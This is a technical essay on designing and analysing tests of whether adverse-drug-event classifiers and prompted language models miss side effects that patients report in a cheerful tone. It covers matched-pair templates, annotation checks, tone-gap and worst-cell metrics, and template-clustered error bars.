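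For their final set of 5,400 pairs, Dokme and colleagues used low settings and three rounds of checks: the automatic one, a second language model, and people who read whatever that model had flagged. They found that the emotional rewriting had changed the content in about 1% of cases, and replaced those. The automatic check relies on numbers in the text. For patients' posts, a program could instead confirm that "Zoloft" and "nausea" are still there, but it would miss a rewrite that changed "nausea" to "a touch of nausea".

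They also added three controls that a test for side effects could copy. The first was a set of paraphrases about as long as the emotional versions but without the emotion. If a classifier misses these too, the rewording caused the misses rather than the tone. The second was a set of versions in archaic or bureaucratic English, to find out whether any unusual style would have the same effect. For the third, they had the model turn the emotional versions back into neutral ones. If the errors disappear, the facts probably survived the first rewrite.

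Language models can also write the templates, which MacPhail and colleagues suggest as a way to add variety. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists the difficulty of designing good templates among CheckList's main weaknesses and mentions two earlier tools, TestAug and SYNTHEVAL, that use language models to reduce it. It also notes that CheckList does not easily capture how different abilities interact. The four-sentence design addresses one such interaction, between recognising harm and coping with tone, but someone has to choose that interaction in advance.

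How freely the model may rewrite is a matter of judgement. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and that looser rewrites are more natural and varied. Its rewrites were training data for sentiment analysis, where variety matters more than a few unintended changes. In a test of tone, every unintended change is another possible explanation for an error, so the edits should probably be smaller.

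### Collecting real favourable reports

The last option is to look for real examples. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) describes this as an alternative to rewriting, in which the effect of sentiment is studied by comparing real five-star and one-star reviews. For side effects, a tester could collect drug reviews with a rating of 8 or more, have people mark the ones that report an ADE, and do the same for reviews with low ratings.

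Sentences from reviews with high ratings are natural, and they can include serious harms that would sound odd in a template. But the tester controls only which sentences to select. Satisfied patients may have milder side effects, describe them more briefly, or take different drugs. If a classifier finds fewer of their ADEs, any of these differences could be the reason. The tester also has to judge the tone of each review, since a high rating does not guarantee cheerful wording.

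Real reports also take more examples than matched pairs to measure the tone gap equally precisely. Suppose a classifier finds 75% of the ADEs in 200 negative reviews and 65% in 200 positive ones. The tone gap is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Now suppose it gets the same percentages on 200 matched pairs, finding the ADE only in the negative version of 24 pairs and only in the positive version of 4. The margin of error falls to about 5 points, because the other 172 pairs, in which it finds both or neither, add no noise.

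Matched pairs are therefore better for testing whether tone causes errors, while real reports give a better estimate of how many reports a classifier misses in practice. A tester who uses both should keep the results separate. If tone affects detection in the matched pairs but not in the real reports, the templates may be too artificial, or real patients may describe their symptoms clearly enough that tone doesn't matter.

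### Checking the cases before using them

The writer of a test case also decides its label, so other people should confirm it by labeling the case themselves, without seeing the intended label. None of them should see both halves of a pair, because comparing the two would reveal what is being tested. For one of their datasets, Kaushik and colleagues had three new workers check each rewritten example and discarded about 9% of the data as a result.

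The negative and positive versions need separate annotator agreement figures, because tone can influence people too. If annotators saw an ADE in 95% of the negative versions but only 80% of the positive ones, a classifier that agreed with them perfectly would have a 15-point tone gap because of a flaw in the test. The simplest remedy is to drop every pair in which the annotators disagree about either version.

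*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can do this check on rewrites that are meant to change the label, comparing 15 models with 90 human participants. The models that came closest to the human judgements were from a different family than the model that wrote the text and had no extra training on the task. Even the best choice was off by about 23 percentage points on average when estimating how many labels had really changed. The human annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55, so some of the rewrites were probably unclear to everyone.

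Wang and colleagues also distinguish between changing the true label and changing a model's prediction. According to *iFlip* (2026), a rewrite's validity is commonly measured by whether it changes the prediction of the model under study. That makes sense for explaining the model's behaviour, but using it to select test cases would be circular, because the tester would keep only the changes of tone that fool the classifier and then report that tone fools it.

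Tone should be rated separately, preferably by people who are not also judging the harm. In Dokme and colleagues' study, people recognised the intended emotion in 86.9% of the rewrites, but in only 55% of the angry ones, which they often mistook for disgust. That mistake would not matter here, because both emotions are negative. However, "neck pain" will lower the rating of even the most cheerful sentence, so tone raters should see both halves of a pair and choose the happier one.

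Naturalness is harder to measure. A common automatic measure, which *iFlip* also uses, is *perplexity*, or how badly a language model predicts the text. Low perplexity is meant to indicate fluent writing, but unnatural text can score low too. Dokme and colleagues' bureaucratic rewrites had a perplexity of 8.09, compared with 13.62 for the original questions, yet received the lowest naturalness rating of all versions. Patients' posts are full of slang and misspellings, so selecting for low perplexity would remove the most lifelike cases. A better check is to mix the test cases with real posts and ask people to guess which are made up.

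Finally, the cases should not contain words that reveal the label. In MacPhail and colleagues' separate test of beneficial effects, every case labeled "ADE" contains the word "problem", and they warn that a model could use it as a proxy. To check for such words, one can delete the drug and the effect from every case and train a simple classifier on the remaining text. If it still predicts the labels better than chance, the remaining text contains clues to them. Kaushik and colleagues report a similar check on a task with pairs of sentences and three possible labels. A model that saw only one sentence of each pair was right 69% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. When they added the rewritten pairs to the training data, such a model did little better than guessing.

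The four sentences about Zoloft would fail this check, because "breakfast" appears only in the cases without harm. A classifier trained on tweets has probably not learned to associate breakfast with safety, so the word should not distort the test results much. It would be a bigger problem if someone later trained a classifier on the same cases. Using a few dozen different harmless sentences and several ways of blaming the drug avoids the problem with little extra work.

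## What the drug side-effect tests showed, and how to read such results

MacPhail and colleagues tested two fine-tuned classifiers on their positively framed cases, and the cheerful wording did not seem to make either perform worse. However, both did very badly on side effects that patients welcome, which affects how to interpret the good result.

### The scores

Both classifiers started from language models published in 2020. BioRedditBERT was trained on medical papers and 800,000 Reddit posts about health, while XLM-RoBERTa is a general multilingual model with no special medical training. MacPhail and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 70% of their 28,468 tweets, used another 10% to choose the settings and kept the remaining 20% for testing. Because few of the tweets report an ADE, the researchers sampled the ones that do more often during training.

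On the held-out tweets, the two classifiers performed almost equally well, with F1 scores on the ADE posts of 0.698 for BioRedditBERT and 0.700 for XLM-RoBERTa. They then classified 11,265 sentences built from templates to test tone, negation, the order of events and welcome effects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Right answer | BioRedditBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
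| Held-out tweets with an ADE | ADE | 68 | 68 |
| Held-out tweets without one | no ADE | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Mild ADE, positive framing | ADE | 72 | 68 |
| Welcome side effect | no ADE | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Similar side effect, unwelcome | ADE | nearly all | nearly all |
| Negated ADE | no ADE | 92 | 94 |
| ADE with an unrelated negation | ADE | 60 | 41 |
| Symptom came before the drug | no ADE | 54–78 | 62–74 |
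| Drug came first, one time phrase | ADE | 90 | 80 |
| Drug came first, no time phrase | ADE | 48 | 25 |

MacPhail and colleagues had suspected that a classifier might use negative tone as a stand-in for harm. If so, recall should have dropped on the positively framed cases, but it was at least as high as on ordinary tweets. They concluded that mild ADEs reported in a positive tone "do not pose a problem".

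In a typical case with a welcome effect, the patient reports losing weight on Effexor XR and adds, "I'm happy because I was trying to lose weight anyway." The right answer in all 120 such cases is "no ADE", but BioRedditBERT gave it in only 9 and XLM-RoBERTa in 7. In another 120 cases, the patient objects to the effect, for instance because they are already underweight, and both classifiers almost always gave the right answer, "ADE". Across all 240 cases, each classifier answered "ADE" 96% of the time. MacPhail and colleagues suggest that the training tweets contained too few welcome effects, or that the models do not use the context that makes an effect welcome.

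Both classifiers usually recognised that "I am taking zoloft without suffering from acid reflux" reports no ADE. They did worse when the negation had nothing to do with the side effect, as in "That's not true, I took zoloft and encountered Insomnia". BioRedditBERT's recall on these ADEs was about 20 points higher than XLM-RoBERTa's, a difference that their F1 scores on ordinary tweets did not show.

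The results for the order of events depended heavily on the wording. XLM-RoBERTa detected 80% of the ADEs in sentences with one time phrase, such as "3 months ago", but only 25% in sentences like "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft". It also wrongly flagged 26% to 38% of the cases where the symptom came before the drug, depending on the type of sentence. So in sentences without a time phrase, it was no more likely to flag a real ADE than a symptom the patient already had.

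### What the good result can mean

Every positively framed case reports an ADE, so a classifier could score 100% on these cases by flagging any post that names a drug and a symptom. The results for welcome effects suggest that the two models do something like this, since they flagged weight loss whether or not the patient was glad of it. But they can't be following the rule strictly, because they correctly rejected more than nine in ten sentences like the one about Zoloft and acid reflux, which also names a drug and a symptom. They also missed about 30% of the positively framed ADEs, which the rule would have caught. Perhaps they flag a drug with a symptom unless certain words, such as "without", count against it, and "happy" is not usually one of those words.

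Research on hate speech shows that a classifier can score well on one half of a test by giving nearly every sentence the same label. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests classifiers on hateful sentences and on harmless ones written to contrast with them. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool, was right about 86.6% of the harmless sentences, but only because it let nearly everything through. It caught 9.0% of the hateful ones. Google's Perspective had the opposite problem with negation. It caught 96.4% of hateful sentences such as those saying that a group's lives "do not matter", but it was right about only 3.8% of harmless ones such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

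One of their BERT classifiers is an even closer parallel. It caught 88.6% of the sentences that openly express hatred of a group, but it also flagged nearly four in five friendly sentences like "I love immigrants". It seems to have reacted to the group's name regardless of tone. A test with only the hateful sentences would have made it look fairly reliable.

The comparison between 72% and 68% is also weak because the two figures come from different kinds of text. The 68% comes from real tweets, in which people misspell words and describe symptoms indirectly. The templates state the drug and the effect outright, so they should be easier to classify.

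The test also has no gloomy versions of the same sentences, and MacPhail and colleagues' other tests don't help much in estimating how the models would have scored on them. On sentences that report an ADE directly and without a cheerful remark, BioRedditBERT's recall ranged from 48% or less to nearly 100%, depending on the wording. Its tone gap would be 18 points if it found 90% of the ADEs in gloomy versions of the positively framed cases, but zero if it found 72%.

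The test of welcome effects provides better evidence against a strong reliance on tone than the test designed to measure it. In the welcome-effects test, the patient is happy whenever the right answer is "no ADE" and unhappy whenever it is "ADE", so a classifier that relied only on tone would have got all 240 cases right. The two models got barely half of them right because they labeled the happy patients "ADE" too.

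But tone could still affect the models in less obvious cases. Weight loss, sleepiness and changes in appetite are familiar side effects, so the models may be confident enough about them that tone makes no difference. The positively framed cases have a similar limitation, because they explicitly name mild effects such as neck pain. Tone is more likely to decide the answer when a patient describes an effect indirectly, such as by writing that they "couldn't be woken", and neither test includes descriptions like this.

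The choice of cheerful remark matters too. "I am happy my symptoms have reduced" mentions the drug's benefit and contains the word "symptoms", which may itself make an "ADE" answer more likely. Using a joke, or thanks for a 14-hour nap, would be a different test.

Röttger and colleagues warn that tests of this kind have only *negative predictive power*, a term they take from earlier work on contrast sets. Failing a test reveals a specific weakness, but passing it shows only that the model lacks that weakness. The two models that passed MacPhail and colleagues' test usually still recognise a plainly stated, mild ADE when the patient adds a happy remark. They therefore don't rely on tone as heavily as Wan and colleagues' BERT detector, which got ten out of eleven texts wrong when tone pointed to the wrong answer. The result doesn't rule out a tone gap of 10 or 20 points, and the positively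 framed cases can't reveal false alarms over angry posts.

The failure on welcome effects is easier to interpret because the test included both kinds of case and the models gave nearly the same answer to both. The finding that similar F1 scores can hide large differences is also still valid.

MacPhail and colleagues published their templates and code, but no later study seems to have reused or extended them. Newer classifiers score higher on ordinary tests. *Waldo*, published in 2025, describes a fine-tuned RoBERTa model that reached an F1 of 0.95 on people's own reports of adverse events, compared with 0.70 for BERT on the same data. The model missed only 12 of about 333 reports. But if favourable reports were as rare in those data as in MacPhail and colleagues' annotated tweets, only about four of the 333 would be favourable, and the model could have missed all of them.

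### Four measures for a fuller test

A fuller test would use the four kinds of sentence described earlier, which report harm or no harm in positive or negative wording. Suppose a tester writes 40 templates and fills each in ten ways, giving 400 matched pairs that report a harm and 400 that don't. A hypothetical classifier flags them as follows.

| | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
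| Harm | 300 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| No harm | 20 of 400 | 120 of 400 |

The top row gives the tone gap:

tone gap = 360/400 − 300/400 = 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, or 15 points.

The *flip rate* is the share of matched pairs in which the answer changes with the tone. Suppose the classifier finds the harm only in the negative version of *b* = 70 pairs and only in the positive version of *c* = 10, out of *n* = 400. Then

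flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n* = 80/400 = 20%.

The tone gap is (*b* − *c*) / *n*, so it cannot exceed the flip rate, but it can be much smaller. If *b* and *c* were both 40, the tone gap would be zero even though tone changed a fifth of the answers. That might happen if some cheerful phrases made the classifier less likely to flag a post and others made it more likely.

A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same answer every time it processes the same sentence, so any flip comes from the change in wording. A prompted model's answer may also change by chance, so the tester has to run each sentence several times to measure how often that happens.

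The *false-alarm rate by tone* is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, calculated separately for each tone. Here it is 20/400 = 5% for positive wording and 120/400 = 30% for negative wording.

This difference could affect reviewers' workload more than the tone gap does. In the invented collection of 10,000 posts from earlier, 2,275 posts are negative and report no ADE. If the 30% rate held there, the classifier would raise about 680 false alarms on them, compared with about 110 at 5%. Only 180 ADE posts are not negative in tone, so a 15-point drop in recall on those would add 27 missed reports, though each missed report matters more than a false alarm.

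*Worst-cell accuracy* is the lowest of the four accuracies:

worst-cell accuracy = min(0.75, 0.90, 0.95, 0.70) = 0.70.

The average over all four cells is 82.5%, but the weakest cell is the one with complaints that report no harm. A tester who used only positively worded reports of harm would have measured 75% recall. That is higher than the 68% that MacPhail and colleagues' models reached on ordinary tweets, so the tester might well have concluded that tone was not a problem.

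The idea comes from general research on spurious correlations. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided their data into groups by label and by the misleading feature. In photographs of birds, where water birds usually appeared against water and land birds against land, an ordinary model was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% in the worst group. For a BERT model that judged pairs of sentences, with negation words as the misleading feature, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. *UNMASK* (2026) applies the same measure to a toxic-comment classifier, with 16 cells combining two labels and eight groups of people.

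The table compares the invented classifier with two that follow a crude rule.

| | Invented classifier | Flags everything | Goes entirely by tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, positive wording | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Tone gap | 15 points | 0 points | 100 points |
| Flip rate | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| False alarms, positive wording | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| False alarms, negative wording | 30% | 100% | 100% |
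| Worst-cell accuracy | 70% | 0% | 0% |

A classifier that flags everything gets a perfect tone gap and flip rate, so those two measures mean little without the false-alarm rates. Worst-cell accuracy is low for both crude rules, but it does not show why a classifier failed. For example, a classifier that missed half the harms in each tone would have low worst-cell accuracy but no tone gap.

When cells are small, the worst one also tends to look worse than it is, because the lowest of four noisy figures is usually low partly by chance. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80% in every cell and each cell held 50 independent cases, the lowest of the four measured accuracies would still average about 74%.

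### Why 2,700 cases are not 2,700 observations

MacPhail and colleagues made 75 cases from each of their 36 templates. One awkward phrase in a template can affect all 75 of its cases, so they are not 75 independent pieces of evidence. This seems to have happened to some extent, since both models' accuracy varied from template to template.

If all 2,700 cases were independent, the 95% margin of error for BioRedditBERT's score would be

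1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 2,700) = 0.017,

or about 2 points either way. At the other extreme, if the model gave the same answer to all 75 cases from a template, there would be only 36 independent results, and the margin would be 15 points.

The truth lies somewhere between, and a formula from survey research shows where. As *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, sets out, the *design effect* is

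1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same template. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. MacPhail and colleagues do not give a value for ρ. With ρ = 0.3, for example, the design effect would be 23.2, the 2,700 cases would be worth about 116, and the margin of error would be 8 points. The recall of 68% on ordinary tweets has a margin of about 4 points as well, so BioRedditBERT's 72% is no evidence that it does better on cheerful posts.

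Adding more drugs and symptoms to the same templates would hardly help. Doubling the cases per template from 75 to 150 would give 5,400 cases, equivalent to about 118 independent ones. Doubling the number of templates to 72 instead would raise the equivalent number of independent cases to about 233.

Correlations of this kind can make a large difference in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Taking the passages into account made the *standard error*, which is roughly half the 95% margin, three times as large. When every template has the same number of cases, Miller's general formula simplifies to

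standard error = √(Σ(*r* − *r̄*)²) / *T*,

where *r* is the result for one template, *r̄* is the average over all templates and *T* is the number of templates. The result can be a recall, a false-alarm rate or a tone gap.

For a measure with no simple formula, such as worst-cell accuracy, the tester can resample by template. With 40 templates, the tester draws 40 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Each time a template is drawn, all its cases, in both tones, go into the new sample. The tester calculates the measure on this sample, repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, describes this method as the "pairs cluster bootstrap". *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples in this way.

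In the invented example, treating the 400 pairs with harm as independent gives a tone gap of 15 points with a margin of about 4. But if the 70 pairs in which the classifier found only the negative version all came from seven templates, and the 10 pairs with the opposite result came from an eighth, the other 32 templates would have no gap. The standard error calculated by template would then be 6.7 points and the margin 13, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The tester would also have learned that the problem lies in seven particular phrasings, which is more useful than knowing the average.

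McNemar's test, a standard check of whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance, treats the pairs as independent, so it would give the same very small p-value whether the 70 pairs came from seven templates or from all 40.

Resampling by template can still understate the uncertainty when there are few templates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests with known true scores and checked how often the calculated range contained the true score. With few cases, both the ordinary bootstrap and Miller's type of standard error gave ranges that were too narrow. A Bayesian model that estimates a separate success rate for each group of related cases gave ranges that contained the true score as often as they should throughout. That model handles a single rate, such as recall on positive wording, and would have to be extended to cover the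 tone gap. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual formulas need at least about 50 groups, and 36 templates fall short of that.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test, which one can apply to templates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tone gap of size δ, a tester needs roughly

7.84 × *v* / δ²

templates, where *v* is the variance of the tone gap between templates. In the invented example, where the gap was all or nothing, *v* is about 0.18, and detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 140 templates. If the gap varied less, with a standard deviation of 20 points, *v* would be 0.04 and about 31 templates would be enough. A small trial run can give an estimate of *v* before anyone writes the full set.

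MacPhail and colleagues also used the same 15 mild effects in every template, so each effect, such as "neck pain", appears in 180 cases. Resampling by template shows only how much the result might change with other phrasings. To see how much it might change with other symptoms, the tester can resample the effects in the same way, or at least list the recall for each one.

None of these calculations can correct for a peculiarity that all the templates share. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports that, in four language tasks, small changes to templates that kept the meaning similar greatly altered the measured bias and sometimes reversed its direction. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. Two current commercial models rated places on traits such as the residents' intelligence, and four rewordings of the instructions did not reveal biases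 that the original wording had hidden. However, one correlation in GPT-6 Luna's ratings almost disappeared when the prompt gave place names and the rewording reversed the rating scale.

MacPhail and colleagues could run a similar check with the 468 template variants their test left unused. These could show whether the scores of 72% and 68% depend on the word that joins the side effect to the happy remark. Each variant differs from its original only in that word, so it would not count as a new template. Testing how classifiers handle other kinds of cheerfulness requires new sentences.

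## Whether prompted language models are also misled by tone

No published study appears to have tested current prompted models on favourable reports of side effects. The evidence comes from related tasks, such as labelling sentiment and giving medical advice, and much of it concerns models that newer ones have replaced.

### Why the problem could shrink or remain

A prompted model has no labelled posts from which to learn a link between negative tone and harm. This may be why the two prompted models that Wan and colleagues tested lost only a few points of accuracy when tone suggested the wrong answer. A prompt can also define harm to include any unwelcome effect, however mild, that the patient connects to a drug. A model that follows this definition should flag a grateful post about nausea.

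However, the general text used to first train a language model also contains many complaints about side effects, so the model may already associate negative tone with side effects. Vague instructions would make this association more likely to affect the answer. For example, if the prompt is "Does this post describe a bad reaction?", it is unclear whether mild nausea is bad enough to count, and the patient's mood may then influence the answer.

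Language models also tend to defer to opinions in the prompt. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o answered medical questions less accurately when the prompt stated outside opinions assertively. If a patient insists that a drug is wonderful and the dizziness is nothing, a model might therefore not report the dizziness. But Live Science describes research in which phrases like "everyone knows this works" made models less likely to accept false medical claims.

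### Neutral statements that models label as emotional

Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, studied associations between words and emotions. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative, and explained that the speaker was not looking forward to the working week. The sentence doesn't mention work or dread.

The study tested five language models on about 20,000 social media texts that human annotators had labelled neutral. Each model was asked whether each text was positive, negative or neutral, using six prompts that varied the wording and the order of the three options. The table shows the percentage of neutral texts that each model labelled positive or negative, averaged over the prompts. The first row gives the error rates of smaller models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the collections these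 texts came from.

| Model | SemEval-2017 | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same collection | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 78.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.4 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 90.2 | 86.2 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to associations the models learned in pretraining, because the errors varied with the kinds of words in a text. Gemma was more likely to wrongly label a text "positive" if it had more words about leisure (a correlation of 0.74), and DeepSeek was more likely to wrongly label a text "negative" if it had more words about work (0.77). These correlations overstate the effect on any single text, because Chen and colleagues grouped texts with similar shares of such words and used each group's average error rate, which removes most of the variation between individual texts.

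Vague instructions could also explain part of the result. None of the six prompts defined "neutral", whereas the fine-tuned models had learned from thousands of examples which texts the annotators considered neutral. When Chen and colleagues applied the model fine-tuned on SemEval-2017 to GoEmotions, where annotators had labelled specific emotions rather than sentiment, its error rate rose from 27.3% to 57.2%. Giving the prompted models the annotators' rules would have helped separate the two explanations.

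These are errors in judging tone, not in detecting harm. A model that wrongly rates the word "Monday" as negative may still recognise a rash as a side effect. But if the model also relies on tone to detect harm, it could make mistakes even on posts with no emotional wording.

### Prompted models on side-effect detection

In *Adverse Drug Reaction Detection on Social Media Based on Large Language Models* (2026), Li and Lin tested prompted models on reports of side effects. Of the 625 tweets they used, 232 reported an adverse drug reaction, as did 2,478 of the 7,474 texts from the patient forum AskAPatient. The table shows recall, in per cent.

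| System | Tweets | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, instructions only | 81.2 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o with five worked examples | 84.3 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B), fine-tuned with explanations | 86.3 | 93.2 |

With instructions alone, GPT-4o missed about 48 of the 232 tweets with a reaction. Knowing how many of those 48 were cheerful would help considerably in judging whether tone misled the model, but Li and Lin analysed other kinds of difficulty. They compared two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 on 100 tweets with a lot of irrelevant or garbled text and 100 with vague wording. One version was trained to write out its reasoning before answering. On the vague tweets, it had a recall of 82.6%, against 75.3% for the other. Since tone matters most in vague reports, labelling these 100 tweets for tone would be a useful next step and take little work.

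The worked examples that helped GPT-4o could also bring back the reliance on tone that prompting avoids. If every example of a side effect is a complaint, the model may learn to look for complaints. Li and Lin chose examples from five clusters of similar texts to cover a range of content, but those clusters may not separate cheerful posts from gloomy ones.

The main public competition in this field is #SMM4H-HeaRD, whose 2025 round included ADE detection in German, French, Russian and English posts from X and patient forums. The 2026 round added Mandarin, Japanese and Farsi for ADE detection. It had eight tasks on health-related text and attracted 110 teams, according to *Overview of the 11th Social Media Mining for Health* (Lopez-Garcia, Acitores Cortina and colleagues, 2026). *Vinland_Vector at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2026* (Das, Aich and Chowdhury, 2026) reports a macro F1, which averages the scores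 of several groups with equal weight, of 0.609. The competition mean was 0.547 and the median was 0.580. The system was a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, so its score is not evidence about prompted models.

### Changing the style of a patient's message

Experiments on medical advice come closer to a controlled test of tone, because researchers rewrite a message and check whether the model's answer changes. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) used 61 invented cancer-patient messages and 147 Reddit posts with medical questions. Llama 3 rewrote them in "colorful" language, to imitate dramatic patients, or in uncertain language, to imitate anxious ones. Other changes, such as adding extra spaces, did not involve tone.

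Four models, including GPT-4, then answered the messages. Llama 3 extracted whether each answer recommended that the patient manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a resource such as a lab test. Models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers also ran the original messages more than once and subtracted the rate at which those answers changed. The table shows the remaining change in percentage points.

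| Change to the message | Manage at home | Visit | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Colorful language changed the most answers, often in a dangerous direction. Recommendations to manage at home that contradicted the clinicians' judgement rose by 5.9 points. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

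But extra spaces alone changed 6.4% more of the answers about managing at home, roughly half the effect of colorful language. Much of the effect of colorful language may therefore come from changing the text in any way. The margins of error for colorful language and for swapping the patient's gender also overlap.

The colorful messages did not sound much happier either. On the Reddit posts, the average sentiment score rose only from −0.279 to −0.240. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the instructions for this kind of rewrite, which call for exclamations such as "wow" and adverbs such as "really". "Wow, my chest really hurts" is livelier than "my chest hurts", but no more positive. The experiment shows that style can change a prompted model's medical advice, but it does not show that a grateful tone hides harm.

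*The MedPerturb Dataset* also compared four models with 36 medical students, who answered the same three questions about original and rewritten cases. The researchers concluded that changes of style affected the models more than the students. They based this on *mutual information*, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the rewritten one:

MI = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) ln[*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

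where *a* and *b* are the two answers and the sum covers all four combinations of yes and no.

Mutual information is a poor measure of stability when one answer is rare, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 1% of cases and never changes an answer. Its mutual information is only 0.06, because its answers barely vary. A student who answers "yes" in half the cases and changes one answer in five, equally often in each direction, scores 0.19. The student is less consistent but scores higher, so the comparison doesn't establish that people are less sensitive to style.

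### When patients play symptoms down

In early 2026, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool OpenAI had launched in January, on something closer to a favourable report. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the test as the tool's first independent safety evaluation. The researchers gave the tool invented cases and asked how urgently the patient needed care. In some cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*, the patient mentioned that friends did not find the symptoms worrying.

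NDTV reports that in borderline cases, such remarks shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). If the tool would otherwise have chosen the less urgent option 10% of the time, this ratio would raise that to 57%. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 29% to 80%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that this test made the tool choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions, unlike a normal conversation with a health chatbot. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, and blame the exam format for the tool's failure to recognise many emergencies. The objection is serious for conclusions about chatbots, but it matters less for a program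 that screens posts, which also has to choose from fixed labels and cannot ask the patient anything.

It is also unclear how far the tool was wrong to consider the friends' remark. Friends may have seen that the patient was walking and talking normally, which is weak evidence that the problem is not urgent. Doctors might also give the remark some weight, so we would need their answers to the same cases, with and without it, to judge whether the tool gave it too much.

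For side-effect detection, the distinction between tone and information is easier to draw, because the label doesn't depend on urgency. Consider what happens when a patient adds a few words to "Zoloft gives me a stiff neck":

| Added words | What changes | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| "haha" | Tone | ADE |
| "but it's nothing serious" | Tone and severity | ADE |
| "but my friends aren't worried" | Other people's view of the severity | ADE |
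| "or maybe it's my new pillow" | The suspected cause | Unclear |

"Nothing serious" suggests that the stiff neck is mild, but mild harms also count as ADEs. A classifier is wrong to drop the report because of those words, though a triage tool could reasonably respond to them. Mentioning the pillow is different, because the patient then no longer clearly blames the drug.

Of these additions, only "haha" tests tone alone. A tester should report results for "nothing serious" and the friends' opinion separately, because even if "haha" doesn't change a model's answer, a statement that plays down the harm might.

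### Running the test on a prompted model

The four-sentence design, which combines harm or no harm with positive or negative wording, also works for prompted models, but it then tests the instructions as well as the model. The tester should finalise the instructions on other examples first, then use the same ones for all four kinds of sentence. Each sentence needs its own conversation so that earlier cases cannot influence the answer. The tester should also record the exact model version and settings, because an update could change the results.

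Running the test with three versions of the instructions would help to locate the cause of any tone gap:

1. A bare question, such as "Does this post report an adverse drug event?"
2. The same question with a definition: an unwelcome effect, however mild, that the writer connects to a drug.
3. The question and definition, plus a statement that a cheerful or angry tone is irrelevant to the label.

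If the gap appears only with the bare question, vague instructions are probably the cause. If it remains with the definition but disappears with the third version, the model can separate tone from harm but doesn't reliably do so without a reminder. If it remains with all three versions, that would suggest deference or associations from pretraining, but this test couldn't distinguish between them.

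A model that follows the third version's "tone is irrelevant" too literally may also ignore the words that show a patient welcomed an effect, and so flag weight loss that the patient wanted. The tester should therefore also run the welcome-effect cases with every version.

The tester should run each sentence perhaps ten times and compare how often the model answers "ADE" to each version, rather than count how often single answers differ. Suppose the model answers "ADE" in 95% of runs on a gloomy sentence and 80% on the cheerful version. One run of each will disagree 23% of the time (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80). But two runs of the gloomy sentence will disagree 9.5% of the time and two runs of the cheerful one 32%, or about 21% on average. Subtracting this run-to-run disagreement from 23% leaves only about 2 points, although the "ADE" rates differ by 15 points.

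In general, if *p* and *q* are the chances of an "ADE" answer to the two versions, the difference that remains after this subtraction is

(*p* − *q*)²,

which is tiny unless the gap is large. It also discards the direction of the gap, so a cheerful tone that makes the model miss harm would look the same as one that makes it find more.

A test with 400 matched pairs that report harm, 400 that don't, ten runs and three versions of the instructions would need 48,000 short answers. *The MedPerturb Dataset* collected 28,800, so this is feasible. If money is short, cutting runs is better than cutting templates, because repeating a sentence gives no information about other phrasings.

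## Reducing a classifier's dependence on tone

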